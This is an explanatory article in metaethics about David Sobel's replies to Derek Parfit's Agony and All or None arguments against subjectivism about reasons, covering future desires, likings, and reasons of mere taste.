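# David Sobel's reply to Parfit's Agony and All or None Arguments against subjectivism about reasons

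## Parfit's two arguments that desires do not give us reasons

Someone who prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla has a reason to order chocolate, but philosophers disagree about where that reason comes from. Some hold that it comes from her preference alone, which makes chocolate the better choice for her. Others hold that a bare preference cannot make anything worth choosing, so the reason must come from some other fact, such as the pleasure she will get from eating the chocolate. The disagreement extends to careers, friendships and moral duties. At its broadest, it is about whether anything is worth wanting apart from the fact that people want it.

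Derek Parfit (1942–2017), a British philosopher at All Souls College, Oxford, argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that desires never give anyone a reason to do anything. David Sobel, a professor of ethics and political philosophy at Syracuse University, has defended the opposing view that they do for much of his career. He replied to a November 2009 draft of Parfit's book in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism* (Sobel 2011). He worked on the paper during a visiting fellowship at Parfit's college and thanks Parfit for his help with it. The paper appeared in volume 6 of *Oxford Studies in Metaethics* (pages 52 to 78), and Sobel reprinted it as chapter 14 of *From Valuing to Value* (Oxford University Press, 2016).

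Most of the paper is about Parfit's Agony Argument. It mentions his All or None Argument only in footnotes, under the name "All or Nothing", so readers have to piece together Sobel's answer to it from his other papers. Parfit also had an Incoherence Argument, which Sobel thinks he had already answered in "Subjectivism and Idealization" (2009), a reply to a similar argument by the philosopher David Enoch.

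### What the two sides disagree about

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing or wanting something, whether or not it moves anyone. If calling an ambulance would save a life, that fact is a reason to call one, even for a bystander who never thinks of it. In an earlier paper, *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit distinguishes normative reasons from motivating reasons, which explain what people do. In his example, a man jumps into a canal because he falsely believes that his hotel is on fire. The belief explains the jump and may make it rational, but nothing counts in favour of jumping. If the canal is frozen and he has not noticed, he has a normative reason to stay where he is, but it cannot move him because he does not know about it.

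Subjectivism is the view that all of a person's reasons for action come ultimately from what she happens to favour or disfavour. Sobel (2005), in *Pain for Objectivists*, puts it in terms of her "contingent concerns", which she might not have had and which no independent standard requires of her. Parfit defines subjectivism more narrowly, counting a theory as subjective only if it derives reasons from facts about what would fulfil a person's *present* desires or aims. The Agony Argument depends heavily on this restriction to present desires and aims.

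Objectivism is the view that reasons come from facts about the things wanted or done, not from the person's favouring them. For example, objectivists say that if a book is worth writing, the facts that make it so give its author a reason to want to write it and a reason to start.

Subjectivists and objectivists often agree about what a person has reason to do. People tend to want things that are worth having, and Parfit allowed that fulfilling a desire may bring pleasure or prevent distress or distraction, any of which an objectivist can count as a reason. In such cases they disagree about what explains the reason, and therefore about how strong it is. On most subjective theories a stronger desire makes for a stronger reason, whereas Parfit held that the strength depends on how good it would be to get the thing, which may have little to do with how much the person wants it.

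Subjectivists do not usually hold that every passing want gives a reason. If a woman wants to take a useless pill because she thinks it will cure her headache, few subjectivists would say that her desire gives her a reason to take it. Parfit therefore argued against what he took to be the best version of the theory, which adds two restrictions. It appeals only to telic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake rather than as a means, and only to those a person has after ideal deliberation. Such deliberation is fully informed and free of procedural error, but does not presuppose which ends are worth having. Someone deliberating this way imagines her options vividly, avoids wishful thinking and gets the probabilities right. Ideal deliberation does not require her to care about her health, say, because a theory with that requirement would assume that health is worth wanting and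 so would not be subjectivist.

These arguments concern what gives us reasons, which is a separate question from what kind of fact it is that something is a reason. Parfit thought that an ordinary natural fact, such as the fact that a drug relieves pain, can give someone a reason, but that the fact that it is a reason is irreducibly normative and can't be captured in purely psychological or causal terms. A subjectivist could accept that our having reasons is an irreducibly normative fact while holding that we have them only where an act would fulfil a desire, and Parfit himself describes theories of this form. Some of his critics dispute his view of the nature of reasons. Smith, in *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, argues that the concept of a reason, which Parfit thought indefinable, can be analysed by way of reasons for belief. Sobel sets that dispute aside and addresses only what gives us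 reasons.

### Pain and the disliking of it

Both arguments rely on examples of agony. Parfit held that a sensation is bad to have only because the person having it dislikes it, and that she has no reason to dislike it. On his account, people simply like some sensations and dislike others, and someone indifferent to a feeling that makes everyone else wince is not overlooking anything. He therefore rejected the view a reader might expect from an objectivist, that the raw feel of pain is bad in itself and people dislike it because it is bad.

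A liking, in this sense, is a favourable reaction to a present sensation that makes having it pleasant, and a disliking is the opposite reaction, which makes it painful or unpleasant. Richard Chappell's blog post *hedonism vs qualia preferentism* (2009) illustrates the position with wine. If fine wine offers the chance of more intense enjoyment than cheap fizz, a person can have a reason to *want* to like fine wine, but she has no reason to like it.

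But Parfit held that once she likes or dislikes a sensation, she has a reason to get it or avoid it. So in the ice cream example, he thought the customer's reason to choose chocolate comes from her enjoying the taste, and that her wanting chocolate gives her no further reason.

That answer depends on likings differing from desires, and Parfit had not always distinguished the two. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to his *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he wrote that what pains and pleasures have in common is their relation to our desires, and that all pains are unwanted while we feel them. In *On What Matters*, he gave that role to likings and dislikings instead. He distinguished these from what he called meta-hedonic desires, which are desires to be, or not to be, in a state of having a sensation one likes or dislikes.

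Take a patient with toothache. She dislikes the throbbing, and she also wants not to be having a throbbing that she dislikes. Parfit, as Sobel quotes him, found four differences between her dislike and her desire:

- Two things would fulfil the desire, since the throbbing might stop, or it might go on while she ceased to mind it. Nothing could fulfil a dislike, or fail to.
- She can dislike only what she is feeling now. She can want not to have toothache next year.
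- Her dislike makes her state a bad one and so gives her a reason to end it. No desire, on Parfit's view, can do that.
- She has a reason for the desire, because the state is bad to be in. She has no reason for the dislike.

### The Agony Argument

Sobel thinks the Agony Argument is Parfit's favourite, since it is the only one Parfit calls "decisive". As Sobel states it, its two premises are that we have reasons now to avoid future agony and that subjective theories cannot account for these reasons. With the intermediate steps filled in, the argument runs as follows.

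1. Everyone has a reason now to want to avoid future agony, and to take steps to avoid it if she can.
2. On a subjective theory, she has this reason only if avoiding the agony would serve some desire or aim that she has now, after ideal deliberation.
3. A person could deliberate ideally and still have no such desire or aim.
4. Subjective theories therefore imply that this person has no reason to avoid her future agony.
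5. By the first step, she does have one. So subjective theories are false.

The third step rests on an imagined case about a person called Agatha here, a name taken from *Beyond Objectivism and Subjectivism*, a later paper on Parfit's book. Agatha knows that some future event will put her in agony. She has all the relevant facts and has made no error of reasoning, but she has no desire now to avoid the agony and no other present aim that avoiding it would serve.

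Parfit expected a subjectivist to object that the case is impossible, because no state would count as agony unless the person in it strongly wanted to be out of it. He granted that Agatha will want to be out of it once she is in agony. But that desire is in the future, and she can know about it now without being moved at all. The argument has to concern *future* agony because someone already in agony has the desire that a subjectivist needs. Parfit did not dispute, for the purposes of this argument, that a subjective theory can explain her reason to make it stop.

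Parfit argued that the subjectivists he was discussing cannot say that Agatha's future desire gives her a reason today, because they derive reasons from present desires alone and their other commitments prevent them from adding future ones. He also thought that they could not solve the problem by making concern for one's own future part of ideal deliberation. As he understood them, procedural rules leave a person free to care about anything or nothing, so Agatha breaks none of them. Sobel accepts the first step and the argument's validity, but disputes the claim that subjectivists cannot base present reasons on future desires. He relies on what he calls the Reasons Transfer Principle: if one will later have a reason to get something, one has a reason now to help bring that about.

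An older objection to subjectivism has much the same form. If subjectivism is true, a person who cares nothing for other people seems to have no reason to treat them decently. Sobel calls this the Traditional Extensional Argument. It concerns the theory's extension, meaning which reasons people have if the theory is true. Mark Schroeder calls objections of this type the Too Few Reasons Objection. Many subjectivists have accepted the result about morality and say that whether someone has a reason to be moral depends on what she cares about.

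Subjectivists would find it much harder to say the same about Agatha. Many theorists deny that everyone has a reason to be moral, but hardly anyone doubts that people have reason to avoid their own future agony. A subjectivist who replied that this reason, too, depends on what one happens to care about at the moment would be rejecting something far more obvious than subjectivism.

### The All or None Argument

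In Parfit's Case Two, a person wants to undergo some future period of agony for its own sake, a desire that hardly anyone has, whereas Agatha's case involves the lack of a common desire. Parfit excludes the usual explanations by stipulating that the person is neither a masochist who wants the pain for sexual pleasure nor a repentant sinner who wants it as a deserved punishment. The agony would neither serve nor frustrate any of the person's other present desires or aims. After ideal deliberation, the person decides to bring the agony about. Behrends (2016), in *Normative Source and Extensional Adequacy*, adds that the person chooses this over every other available act, which makes clear that no competing option has a better claim.

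The argument based on this case takes up a few lines on page 90 of the first volume of *On What Matters*. The restatement below uses Behrends's numbering of the steps.

1. Suppose that desires do give us reasons for acting. Then all that counts is whether an act would fulfil the telic desires we now have after ideal deliberation. What those desires are *for* makes no difference.
2. So either every such desire gives a reason, or none does.
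3. If every one did, a person could have a decisive reason to put herself in agony for its own sake, to waste her life, or to pursue any number of other bad or pointless aims.
4. Nobody could have a reason like that.
5. So none of these desires gives anyone a reason, and no one has a desire-based reason to want anything or to do anything.

In the second step, the choice between all and none applies only to telic desires that survive ideal deliberation. Parfit had already set aside whims and desires that rest on false beliefs.

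The claim that content makes no difference comes from how subjectivists explain reasons. Behrends illustrates it with two of Schroeder's characters, Ronnie and Bradley, who are both invited to a party with dancing. Ronnie loves to dance and Bradley hates it, so Ronnie has a reason to go that Bradley lacks. A subjectivist explains this by what each man wants, not by the merits of dancing. If Ronnie's desire to dance is enough to give him a reason, then a desire for agony should be enough to give one to the person in Case Two, whose desire is just as telic and well informed. The third step draws that consequence. By a "decisive" reason Parfit meant one strong enough to settle what a person ought to do, so the argument implies that the person in Case Two ought to go ahead.

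According to the Agony Argument, subjectivism leaves Agatha without a reason she plainly has, whereas according to the All or None Argument, it yields an absurd reason in Case Two. If the Agony Argument succeeds, at least one of our reasons does not come from present desires, but desires might still give us others, including a reason to order chocolate. If the All or None Argument succeeds, no desires give us reasons. As Behrends points out, this conclusion is logically stronger than the denial of subjectivism, since someone could reject subjectivism and still think that some desires give reasons.

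The stronger conclusion also makes Parfit's separation of likings from desires harder for him to give up. He held that likings give us reasons, so if a liking were a kind of desire, some desires would give reasons, and the last step of the All or None Argument would contradict his own account of pain and pleasure. Sobel makes this point in a footnote, where he reports that Parfit, in conversation, was inclined to rest the Agony Argument less on the separation and more on the claim that subjectivists cannot appeal to future desires. Parfit cannot make that shift in the All or None Argument. The separation is hardest to defend in what Sobel calls matters of mere taste, such as the choice between chocolate and vanilla, where the better option seems to depend only on what the person likes.

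## Sobel's answer on future agony

Sobel agrees that everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony. He also gives up the easiest defence of subjectivism, which is that anyone who vividly imagined her future agony would want to avoid it. An accurate impression of the pain would probably end most real people's indifference, which usually arises because future pain is, in Henry Sidgwick's phrase, "foreseen but not fore felt". But Sidgwick, a Victorian moral philosopher, doubted that it would do so for everyone, and Sobel accepts this. He adds that even if all humans would respond this way, that would not be enough, because subjectivists want to explain the reasons of any agent at all, and other kinds of agent might not respond as humans do.

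Sobel himself answers that subjectivists can build concern for one's later reasons into ideal deliberation and still be subjectivists.

### The Reasons Transfer Principle

Once Agatha is in agony, her desire to be out of it will give her a reason to end it. By the Reasons Transfer Principle, that future reason gives her a reason now to avoid the agony. A principle about agony alone would be enough to answer Parfit, but Sobel thinks a more general principle would have to explain why the narrow one is true. He calls his own wording "an unhappily vague placeholder" for a more detailed principle.

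An example with invented numbers shows the difference the principle makes. Suppose Agatha can take a bitter medicine today, and her desire to avoid the taste has a strength of 2. If she doesn't take it, next week she will have a pain that she dislikes with a strength of 100. She has no desire today about next week. If only present desires count, she has a reason of weight 2 against taking the medicine and no reason for it, so she ought not to take it. Even a present concern for next week with a strength of 1 would not change this. On Sobel's view, next week's dislike gives her a reason of weight up to 100 to take the medicine today. The principle does not fix how much of the later reason's weight carries over to the present, but she ought to take the medicine if more than 2 per cent does.

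Sobel thinks his principle is procedural in the sense Parfit required. It gives Agatha no guidance until she comes to care about something, and it leaves her free to care about anything. By contrast, a rule that everyone has a reason to help people in distress would direct her to a particular end whatever she cared about.

Parfit suggested to Sobel in conversation that a procedural rule may govern only what goes into deliberation, such as information, and never what comes out. A rule that Agatha must end up caring about next week would fail that test. Sobel replies that transitivity would fail it too. Transitivity requires someone who prefers apples to pears and pears to plums to prefer apples to plums, and philosophers have always treated this requirement as procedural although it rules out certain results. The comparison shows that a procedural rule can limit results. It is less clear that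 the comparison extends to the transfer principle, because transitivity relates preferences a person already has, whereas the transfer principle relates her present attitudes to one she doesn't have yet.

Sobel argues that the principle can apply even to people who don't care about following it, because subjectivism itself works that way. If a person could cancel the reason-giving force of her desires by not caring whether desires give reasons, subjectivism would be false of her. The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued that once subjectivists accept an unconditional command to take the means to one's ends, they have no principled ground for refusing other unconditional commands, including moral ones. Sobel thinks they do have one, because taking the means serves a person's concerns whatever they are, and so does providing for her later concerns, while helping strangers may serve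 none of them.

Sobel (2017) recognises in *How to be a Subjectivist* that a rule can leave people's ends open and still be unacceptable. A theory that counted only the desires people have on Tuesdays, or while wearing a hat, would leave their ends open but be arbitrary. He therefore adds that the procedure must plausibly bring out what the person really cares about. The transfer principle meets this requirement only if next week's concerns count as Agatha's own in whatever sense matters today, and much of the later criticism is about whether they do.

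### Pain on future Tuesdays

Michael Smith offers subjectivists another way to reach the same result. His argument concerns an imagined person who cares about his future pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. Smith argues that this person draws an arbitrary distinction, which makes his desires less coherent and unified than other people's. Ideal deliberation makes desires more coherent, so it would remove the indifference. A person who cares about present agony but ignores future agony draws the same kind of arbitrary distinction.

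Parfit replied that subjectivists cannot call the line arbitrary. He argued that a preference is arbitrary when nothing about the two options gives us a reason to prefer one of them. To condemn indifference to pain on Tuesdays, we must therefore claim that we have no reason to mind an ordeal less because it falls on a Tuesday, but do have a reason to mind it less if it is less painful. Both claims are about what Parfit called object-given reasons, which come from facts about the thing wanted. He held that subjectivists deny that such reasons exist.

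Sobel objects that this begs the question. If Agatha's future desire to be out of agony gives her a reason now to want to avoid that agony, the reason comes from the fact that she will want the agony to stop. This is a fact about the agony, so the reason is object-given by Parfit's definition, but its ultimate source is a desire that she has no reason to have. Assuming that only objectivists can accept such reasons means assuming that ideal deliberation cannot require people to care now about what they will care about later, which is the point in dispute.

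Parfit returned to coherence in *Responses*, a set of replies to critics published in 2017, where he argues that desires do not conflict in the way beliefs do. Conflicting beliefs cannot all be true, whereas conflicting desires merely cannot all be fulfilled. Someone who wants to save one person's life and another person's sight, but can't do both, is not irrational for wanting both. This is a fair objection to Smith's argument, but it doesn't apply to Sobel's, which makes no use of coherence. If the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays will hate the pain when Tuesday comes, he has a reason to avoid it under the transfer principle, however well his indifference fits with his other desires.

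### The restriction to present desires

Sobel observes that Parfit gives no argument in his book for restricting subjectivism to present desires. He thinks the restriction makes sense only if Parfit's real target was a view held by the English philosopher Bernard Williams. Williams argued that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to be motivated to do it, because he thought reasons must be able to explain what people do. A desire Agatha will have next week cannot explain anything she does today, so on his view it cannot give her a reason today. Parfit defended the restriction in an earlier draft by attributing this view to some subjectivists, but he later removed the argument.

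Williams's view does not represent subjectivism well. Many Kantians accept it, although they deny that reasons depend on what people happen to want. Subjectivists have also already abandoned it in the theories that Sobel considers the most developed, ideal-adviser theories. Peter Railton seems to have been the first to propose one, in 1986. On such a theory, a person's reasons depend on what a fully informed version of herself would want her, as she actually is, to do. Suppose she has a reason to find out more about a medical treatment. Her ideal adviser wants her to look it up but has no motive to do the same, since the adviser already knows the answer. The actual person has not deliberated soundly and may have no motive either. She therefore has a reason that need not move anyone. If the restriction to present desires depends on Williams's requirement, Parfit's definition leaves out the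 version of subjectivism that he seemed to regard as the best.

Sobel adds that even if accepting the transfer principle did make a theory objectivist, the theory would still trace all of a person's reasons to concerns that she has no reason to have, together with effective ways of getting what she wants over her whole life. The Agony Argument offers no objection to that theory, so he advises subjectivists to "get over the loss of the label" and accept it.

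In his 2017 replies, Parfit comes close to agreeing that much of the dispute is about the label "subjectivism". Answering Julia Markovits, a defender of subjectivism, and without mentioning Sobel, he repeats that subjectivists appeal only to present desires. He then describes a theory on which a person's well-being consists partly in the fulfilment of her present and future desires, and she has reason to promote her well-being whether or not she cares about it now. He classes this theory as objectivist, and says that if Markovits accepts it, their main disagreements are resolved. He also says that his main objection to subjectivism is that it implies we have no reasons to *want* anything, even to want to avoid agony. But on Sobel's version, Agatha does have a reason to want to avoid her agony, because she will intensely dislike it, and Parfit explains the reason in almost the same words.

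The two views still differ. On the theory Parfit describes, Agatha's reason comes from the fact that agony would be bad for her. A defender of that theory can easily add that agony is bad for other people and that this gives Agatha reasons too. On Sobel's view, all her reasons must come from her own present or future concerns.

### My future self and other people

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel questioned whether a view like Sobel's can let a person's future concerns give her reasons now without letting other people's concerns do the same. He suggested that whatever justifies moving from a person's point of view at a single moment to her point of view over her whole life may also justify moving to the point of view of everyone together. If Agatha must heed concerns that she does not have now but will have next week, it is unclear why she may ignore concerns that her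 neighbour already has.

Sobel answers that which concerns give an agent reasons depends on what sort of thing an agent is. If creatures existed only for a moment, each with a different successor in the same body, a subjectivist should say that their reasons come from their concerns at that moment. But people last through time. Agatha's concerns next week will still be her own, so a theory of her reasons can include them while leaving out her neighbour's. He thinks it would be arbitrary to start from her present concerns and demand an argument for adding the rest.

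Shemmer (2020), himself a subjectivist, gives the fullest criticism of this answer in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*. He accepts that people persist through time but denies that this settles which of their reasons count today. For example, a person's birthday ten years from now is her birthday, but she need not celebrate it this year. He also finds Sobel's defence of the principle circular. Sobel says that following it serves a person's concerns, but this is true only if "her concerns" already includes her future ones. Shemmer concedes that it would be equally circular for a subjectivist to assume that only present concerns count.

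The charge of circularity is less serious in the dispute with Parfit than in the dispute among subjectivists. Parfit insists that Agatha has a reason today, so Sobel only needs to show him that a subjectivist can consistently agree. Sobel acknowledges that he has done little to show that the principle is true, beyond pointing to how intuitive it is. Those who doubt that Agatha has this reason will want more argument, and Shemmer reports that Sharon Street is one of them. Street holds that future agony matters to a person's present decisions only if that person has a present desire it bears on, such as a general wish for a pleasant future. Nearly everyone has such a desire, and Street thinks we mistakenly generalise from our own case to people who don't.

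Shemmer rejects that position too, because people often think they should look after their future health even when their present desires strongly favor doing otherwise. On his intermediate view, future reasons count today only sometimes. People often misjudge what they really care about, and this can justify a policy of giving future reasons weight instead of consulting their apparent desires each time.

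### Motivation and the usual case for subjectivism

Readers of Sobel's paper often told him that the transfer principle gives up the main attraction of Williams's view, since Agatha may not be moved now by what she will want next week. Sobel replies with an argument that Korsgaard used against Williams. Williams required that a reason be able to motivate a person *after sound deliberation*. We must know what sound deliberation involves before we can apply that test, so we cannot use it to decide whether some pattern of reasoning is part of sound deliberation. If sound deliberation includes the transfer principle, then a person who deliberates soundly will be moved by her future concerns, and the reason meets Williams's requirement. Agatha's indifference would show only that she has not deliberated soundly. The principle is therefore compatible with the requirement, but the case for including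 it in sound deliberation must be made on other grounds.

Heathwood, in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare*, presses a broader version of the worry. He considers four common arguments for subjectivism. Two rest on the idea that a reason must be able to explain what a person does, or at least to move her when it is put to her in the right way. A third is that "she has a reason" makes clear sense only if it means that she would be motivated after deliberating rationally. The fourth is that subjectivism fits a naturalistic picture of the world, because the pull of a reason can be reduced to the pull of a desire. All four connect present reasons with present motivation, but a desire someone will have in twenty years may not move her today. Heathwood concludes that Parfit was right to place theories that appeal to future desires outside subjectivism, and that the issue is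 more than verbal. Telling a smoker that she has a reason to quit, when nothing could make her care about her later illness, sounds to him like objectivism.

In a footnote, Heathwood exempts subjectivists who use none of these arguments, "if there are any". Sobel is very nearly one of them. In his 2017 essay, he advises against arguing for subjectivism from motivation and declines to rest his case on naturalism. He also says he finds subjectivism more tempting as an account of what gives us reasons than as an account of what a reason is, which leaves him little use for the argument about meaning. Heathwood's objection therefore largely does not apply to him, but he has to rest the positive case for subjectivism almost entirely on matters of mere taste.

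### The wish to drive a fire truck

If desires that a person does not have yet can give her reasons, desires that she no longer has might seem to do so too. A five-year-old may want to drive a fire truck when he is 50. If he has lost interest by then, it would be absurd to say that he has a reason to drive one.

Sobel replies that the principle only gives people reasons now based on reasons they will have later, and does not determine which desires give reasons. A subjectivist could say that only "now-for-now" desires do, which is the philosopher R. M. Hare's term for present desires for something in the present. On this view, the child's wish never gave him a reason, because it was about a time 45 years away, so the principle has no later reason to apply to. Agatha's desire during her agony is for it to stop right then. That desire gives her a reason at the time, so the principle can give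 her a reason beforehand.

Shemmer calls the restriction ad hoc. He also thinks it implausible, since most of what we want for its own sake lies in the future, like dancing tonight or having ice cream for dessert. This second objection is weaker than it looks, because if the diner still wants the ice cream when it arrives, that later desire gives him a reason, and by the transfer principle he already has that reason when he orders. As for the first objection, Heathwood supplies a rationale for the restriction, at least where a person's own good is concerned. Using Richard Brandt's case of a six-year-old who wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday, he argues that getting what we once wanted does us no good if we have stopped wanting it.

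But Heathwood also draws a conclusion that subjectivists may not like. Our acts affect only the future, so if a desire counts only when we have it at the time of getting what we want, only our future desires, never our present ones, give us reasons to act. Bramble, reviewing *From Valuing to Value*, describes Sobel's position as a "temporally-neutral subjectivism", on which a person's informed concerns at every time count. With the now-for-now restriction, its practical guidance depends entirely on what she will want later, which makes it very different from the theory that Parfit set out to refute.

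### Future desires that conflict, or never arise

Sobel admits that he has no full answer to two kinds of case. In the first, a decent person knows that she will become vicious and will then have strong desires to torture. As it stands, the principle seems to give her a reason today to help her later self do it. The second kind is milder. In Shemmer's example, a scholar foresees that he will lose all his intellectual interests and live for money. He doesn't think the later life illegitimate, but it has no appeal for him, and the question is whether he must start working towards it now.

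The obvious repair, suspending the principle when a person's present values oppose her future ones, would be awkward for both Parfit and Sobel. As Sobel notes, Parfit holds that future agony gives us reasons whatever our present attitude to the person who will suffer it. The difficulty for Sobel is that if Agatha despised the person she was going to become, she might lose her reason to spare that person agony, and the original objection would apply again.

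The other unsolved case concerns desires that may never arise. Sobel concedes that the principle does not cover what reasons a person has now because she might later want to paint. The same difficulty arises with agony. If Agatha takes her medicine, next week's pain never comes, and neither does her desire to be rid of it. Read literally, the principle then gives her no reason to take the medicine now, because she will have no later reason to be rid of the pain. To get the right result, a subjectivist has to count the desire she would have if she did not take it. But it would be hard to justify counting every desire a person would have under some course of action, since she might be able to make herself want almost anything.

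In the abstract of a talk, *Future Desires, the Agony Argument, and Subjectivism about Reasons*, Eden Lin (2017) names Sobel and argues that subjectivists can answer Parfit by appealing to future desires only if they accept an otherwise implausible view about which future desires count. Lin was more hopeful in his 2020 paper of the same title. Summarising that paper in *Philosopher Spotlight*, Lin (2021) says that a subjectivism that includes future desires has significant advantages over one restricted to present desires, but must specify which of a person's possible future desires give her reasons now. He proposes a way to do so and extends it to theories that appeal to the desires people would have if suitably idealised.

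## Sobel's answer on whether any desire gives a reason

In the 2011 paper, Sobel answers the All or None Argument only in a footnote, where he argues that if likings are desires, Parfit must admit that some desires give reasons.

### Whether likings are desires

Parfit denied that likings are desires because he found four differences between likings and meta-hedonic desires. Sobel replies that the two could be different kinds of desire. Anyone who counts likings as desires should expect them to differ from meta-hedonic desires, because the two have different objects. A liking is for a particular sensation, such as the taste of chocolate, while a meta-hedonic desire is for the state of having a sensation one likes, whatever that sensation is.

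Sobel also examines the differences Parfit saw between likings and desires. Parfit pointed out that two things could fulfil the toothache patient's desire. Sobel replies that many desires are not like that. Someone who wants to smell a flower does not get what she wants by losing the wish to smell it. Parfit added that nothing can fulfil a liking. Sobel answers that likings, like desires, have objects that a person either gets or fails to get. One glass may not end a liking for Lagavulin whisky, but it does not end a settled preference for Lagavulin over Talisker either. He concedes that likings and desires may differ in form, since people want something to be the case but simply like a taste. He doesn't see why that would let likings but not desires give reasons.

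Parfit next argued that people can like only what they are feeling now. Sobel thinks some desires may have the same limit, such as those that only a present sensation can satisfy. Parfit's claim that likings give reasons and desires cannot assumes what he needs to show, and he told Sobel that he had not meant it as an argument. The remaining difference is that we have reasons for our meta-hedonic desires but none for our likings. Sobel does not reply to this separately, but subjectivists already hold that all reasons start from desires that nobody has a reason to have, and likings fit that description well.

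Sobel's positive argument concerns the strength of reasons. Agony gives a person a stronger reason than a mild ache does because she dislikes it more. To find out which of two sensations she likes more, we would have to acquaint her with both and ask which she would rather have, purely for how it feels, and her answer would express a preference. Even if liking something more is not the same as preferring it in this way, Sobel needs only that the two always go together, because Parfit's objection concerns which reasons people have. Roger Crisp offers the counterexample of someone who has never felt serious pain and briefly wants to feel it for the novelty, without enjoying it. Sobel replies that this person wants the pain because it is new, not for how it feels in itself.

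Heathwood agrees with Parfit about future desires but with Sobel on this point. Nobody can like an experience without being aware of it, which suggests to Heathwood that liking combines awareness with something else, most naturally a desire.

Tanyi (2011), in *Sobel on Pleasure, Reason, and Desire*, draws on philosophers who describe liking as a primitive reaction that need not be about anything, as in a diffuse good mood. He also cites the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who locates liking in the brain's opioid systems and wanting in its dopamine system. Addicts, for example, may want a drug but get no pleasure from it. Tanyi accepts that the science cannot settle what a desire is. The addict's case shows only that people can want something without liking it, which we should expect if liking is one kind of wanting among several. Objectless good moods are harder for Sobel to explain, but they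 have little bearing on the case of ice cream, where people plainly like the taste.

### Favouring without desiring

Even if likings are desires, subjectivists cannot immediately appeal to them, because they deny that every desire gives a reason. Sobel argues that likings would be the desires subjectivists should trust most. On his view, a desire has authority when the person has an accurate idea of what they desire. In *Pain for Objectivists*, he gives the example of someone who strongly wants pineapple but is badly mistaken about how it tastes, so that in an important sense the desire is not for pineapple. Someone eating the pineapple is in the best possible position to know how it tastes.

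If likings are not desires, Sobel has a fallback reply that distinguishes two versions of subjectivism. Motivational subjectivism traces reasons only to states that move people to act, such as desires, aims and intentions. Pro-attitude subjectivism traces them to any attitude of favouring or disfavouring, whether or not it moves anyone. Sobel thinks the dispute has always been about whether reasons come from our happening to favour things or from standards independent of our favouring, so likings belong on the subjectivist side whatever we call them. He suspects that Parfit considered only the motivational version because Parfit believed that many twentieth-century philosophers had confused the force of a reason with the force of a motive. If likings are not desires, Parfit can keep his conclusion that no desire gives a reason, but he has not refuted pro-attitude subjectivism.

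Parfit also loses one of his arguments against the view that desires give reasons. He wrote that subjective theories are "built on sand" because they derive all reasons from desires we have no reason to have. Sobel replied in 2005 that the sand must then be "firm enough to stand upon", since Parfit himself holds that our likings give us reasons even though we have no reason to have them.

Parfit could reply that the All or None Argument concerns only the telic desires that a person has *now*, after ideal deliberation. A customer who orders chocolate ice cream will start liking its taste only when she eats it, and that liking won't result from deliberation. Parfit could therefore grant that likings are desires and still hold that none of the desires he was discussing gives a reason.

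This reply works for the ice cream but is less convincing for someone in a hot bath who likes the warmth and is disposed to stay. Parfit used "desire" broadly enough to cover any state of being motivated, so her attitude seems to qualify, and it is present, telic and well informed. He would have to say that her reason to stay comes entirely from how much she will like the next few minutes. The reply also makes his conclusion less interesting, since, as Sobel remarked about an earlier version of Parfit's view, "desires never give reasons" is a less exciting claim if future desires are an exception.

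### The argument from mere taste

The main support for Sobel's view that some desires give reasons comes from matters of mere taste. In 2005, Sobel distinguished "strong objectivism", the view that none, or almost none, of our reasons depend on concerns we merely happen to have, from "weak objectivism", which allows that a significant number do. The All or None Argument is meant to rule out even weak objectivism.

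Strong objectivists have to explain why one person should order chocolate and another strawberry when neither flavour is better for everyone. They usually appeal to pleasure, so Sobel asks what pleasure is. If it is a distinctive sensation, as pins and needles is, a person could have it without liking it, and it is hard to see what mistake she would be making. Sidgwick looked for a feeling common to all pleasures and could not find one. If instead a sensation is pleasant only because the person likes or wants it, her reason depends on her attitude.

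T. M. Scanlon tried to avoid both results by suggesting that wanting a sensation while having it affects the experience, and that the quality of this whole experience gives the reason. Sobel asks whether the person must also like the altered experience. If she must, her reason still depends on a liking. If she need not, Scanlon's theory could recommend an experience she dislikes.

Heathwood accepts that pleasure involves desire but still denies that desires give reasons. On his view, the reason to choose chocolate comes from the combination of tasting it and wanting to be tasting it. Part of a reason-giving whole need not give a reason by itself. If knowledge is good for us, for example, we have reason to acquire it. We can only know what is true, but it doesn't follow that we have a reason to make things true. Heathwood thinks his view also avoids basing reasons on arbitrary desires, because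 the combination is a good state to be in and the desire alone is not.

Sobel asks us to imagine two people having the same experience, which only one of them wants. On Heathwood's view, only that person had a reason to get it, and the desire is the only difference between them. This does not show that the desire alone provides the reason, since truth can be the only difference between knowing something and merely believing it, even though knowledge requires more than truth. Sobel's stronger point is that any other sensation would have done just as well if the person had wanted it, so the sensation matters only as the object of the desire. Subjectivists already say that what is worth having is getting what one wants, which takes both a desire and an object, so Heathwood's view seems to be the same as theirs.

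Tanyi argues that even if likings are desires, a pleasant experience gives a reason because it feels good, not because it fulfils a desire. He thinks particular pleasures are different ways of feeling good, as red is one way of being coloured, so Sidgwick's failure to find a sensation common to all pleasures is no objection. Sobel (2019), in *The Case for Stance-Dependent Reasons*, points out that a subjectivist can also say that a sensation is good or bad because of how it feels. Someone may prefer Diet Coke to Diet Pepsi because of the taste and not the advertising, even though her liking is what makes the taste good for her. Tanyi himself says that pleasant experiences have the liking in common, so it is unclear what feeling good adds to being liked.

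### Arbitrary and pointless preferences

The 2019 paper defends what Sobel calls the Modest Claim. According to this claim, at least in matters of mere taste, what a person favours helps to give her reasons, even when nothing about the options calls for favouring one over another. Many philosophers reject even this, some because such preferences are arbitrary and they doubt that anything arbitrary can give a reason.

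Sobel thinks this worry gets its appeal from cases like the one in Plato's *Euthyphro*, a dialogue about whether things are good because the gods love them or the gods love them because they are good. It would be absurd if torturing babies were wrong only because God happened to dislike it. We are confident that it is wrong whatever God's attitude is, so an attitude that nothing guides seems arbitrary. We have no similar confidence about desserts. If a dinner guest asks her host what to bring and he says he likes salty caramel, she is unlikely to object that his preference is arbitrary and gives her no reason to think he would be better off with it.

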